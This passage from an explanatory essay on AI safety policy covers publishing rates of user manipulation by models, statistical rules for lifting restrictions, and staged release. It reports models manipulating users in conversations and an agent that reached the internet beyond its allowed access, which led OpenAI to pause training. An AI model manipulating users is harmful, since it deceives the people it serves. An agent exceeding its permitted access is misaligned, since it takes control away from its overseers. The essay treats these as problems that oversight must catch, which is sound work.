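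Published rates would let outsiders check whether a developer had kept to its limits. But if each company uses its own test, publishing can hurt the company that looks hardest for manipulation. A company that uses a sensitive judge and finds manipulation in 0.5% of conversations will look worse than a competitor that uses a weak judge and finds it in 0.1%. Companies should therefore publish the number of conversations tested, the judge's error rates and the definition of manipulation along with the rate.

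### When should the developer lift the safeguards?

After fixing a model, the developer needs a rule for lifting the restrictions. If a drop in the count from ten to nine is enough, the developer can repeat the test until it gets a lucky result. The limit for lifting restrictions should therefore be lower than the limit for imposing them, and the model should have to meet the lower limit more than once.

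For example, the developer could require five or fewer cases in each of two consecutive tests of 10,000 new conversations. A model whose true rate was still at the lower limit would have about a 7% chance of passing one test and a 0.5% chance of passing both. A model that had improved to two cases in 10,000 would pass both about 97% of the time. The developer would have to report every attempt, since a model that took the tests often enough would eventually pass.

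Passing shouldn't end all the precautions at once. In a September 2026 revision of its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. A developer could first extend the model to more users, then let it handle the restricted subjects, and keep monitoring throughout. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, after an agent reached the internet and the company paused training of its most advanced models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI resumed training but will block internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate. This replaced a broad restriction with a narrower one, though OpenAI alone will judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

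The decision to lift safeguards should apply only to the version that passed. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle but concluded afterwards that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". A later version would at least have to repeat the propensity test.

A developer may also have good reason to change the trigger itself, for instance if experiments show that one of the tactics it counts has no effect on people. The developer should apply the change only to future models and publish its reasons. A developer that could raise the threshold after a model exceeded it would never have to act on the trigger.
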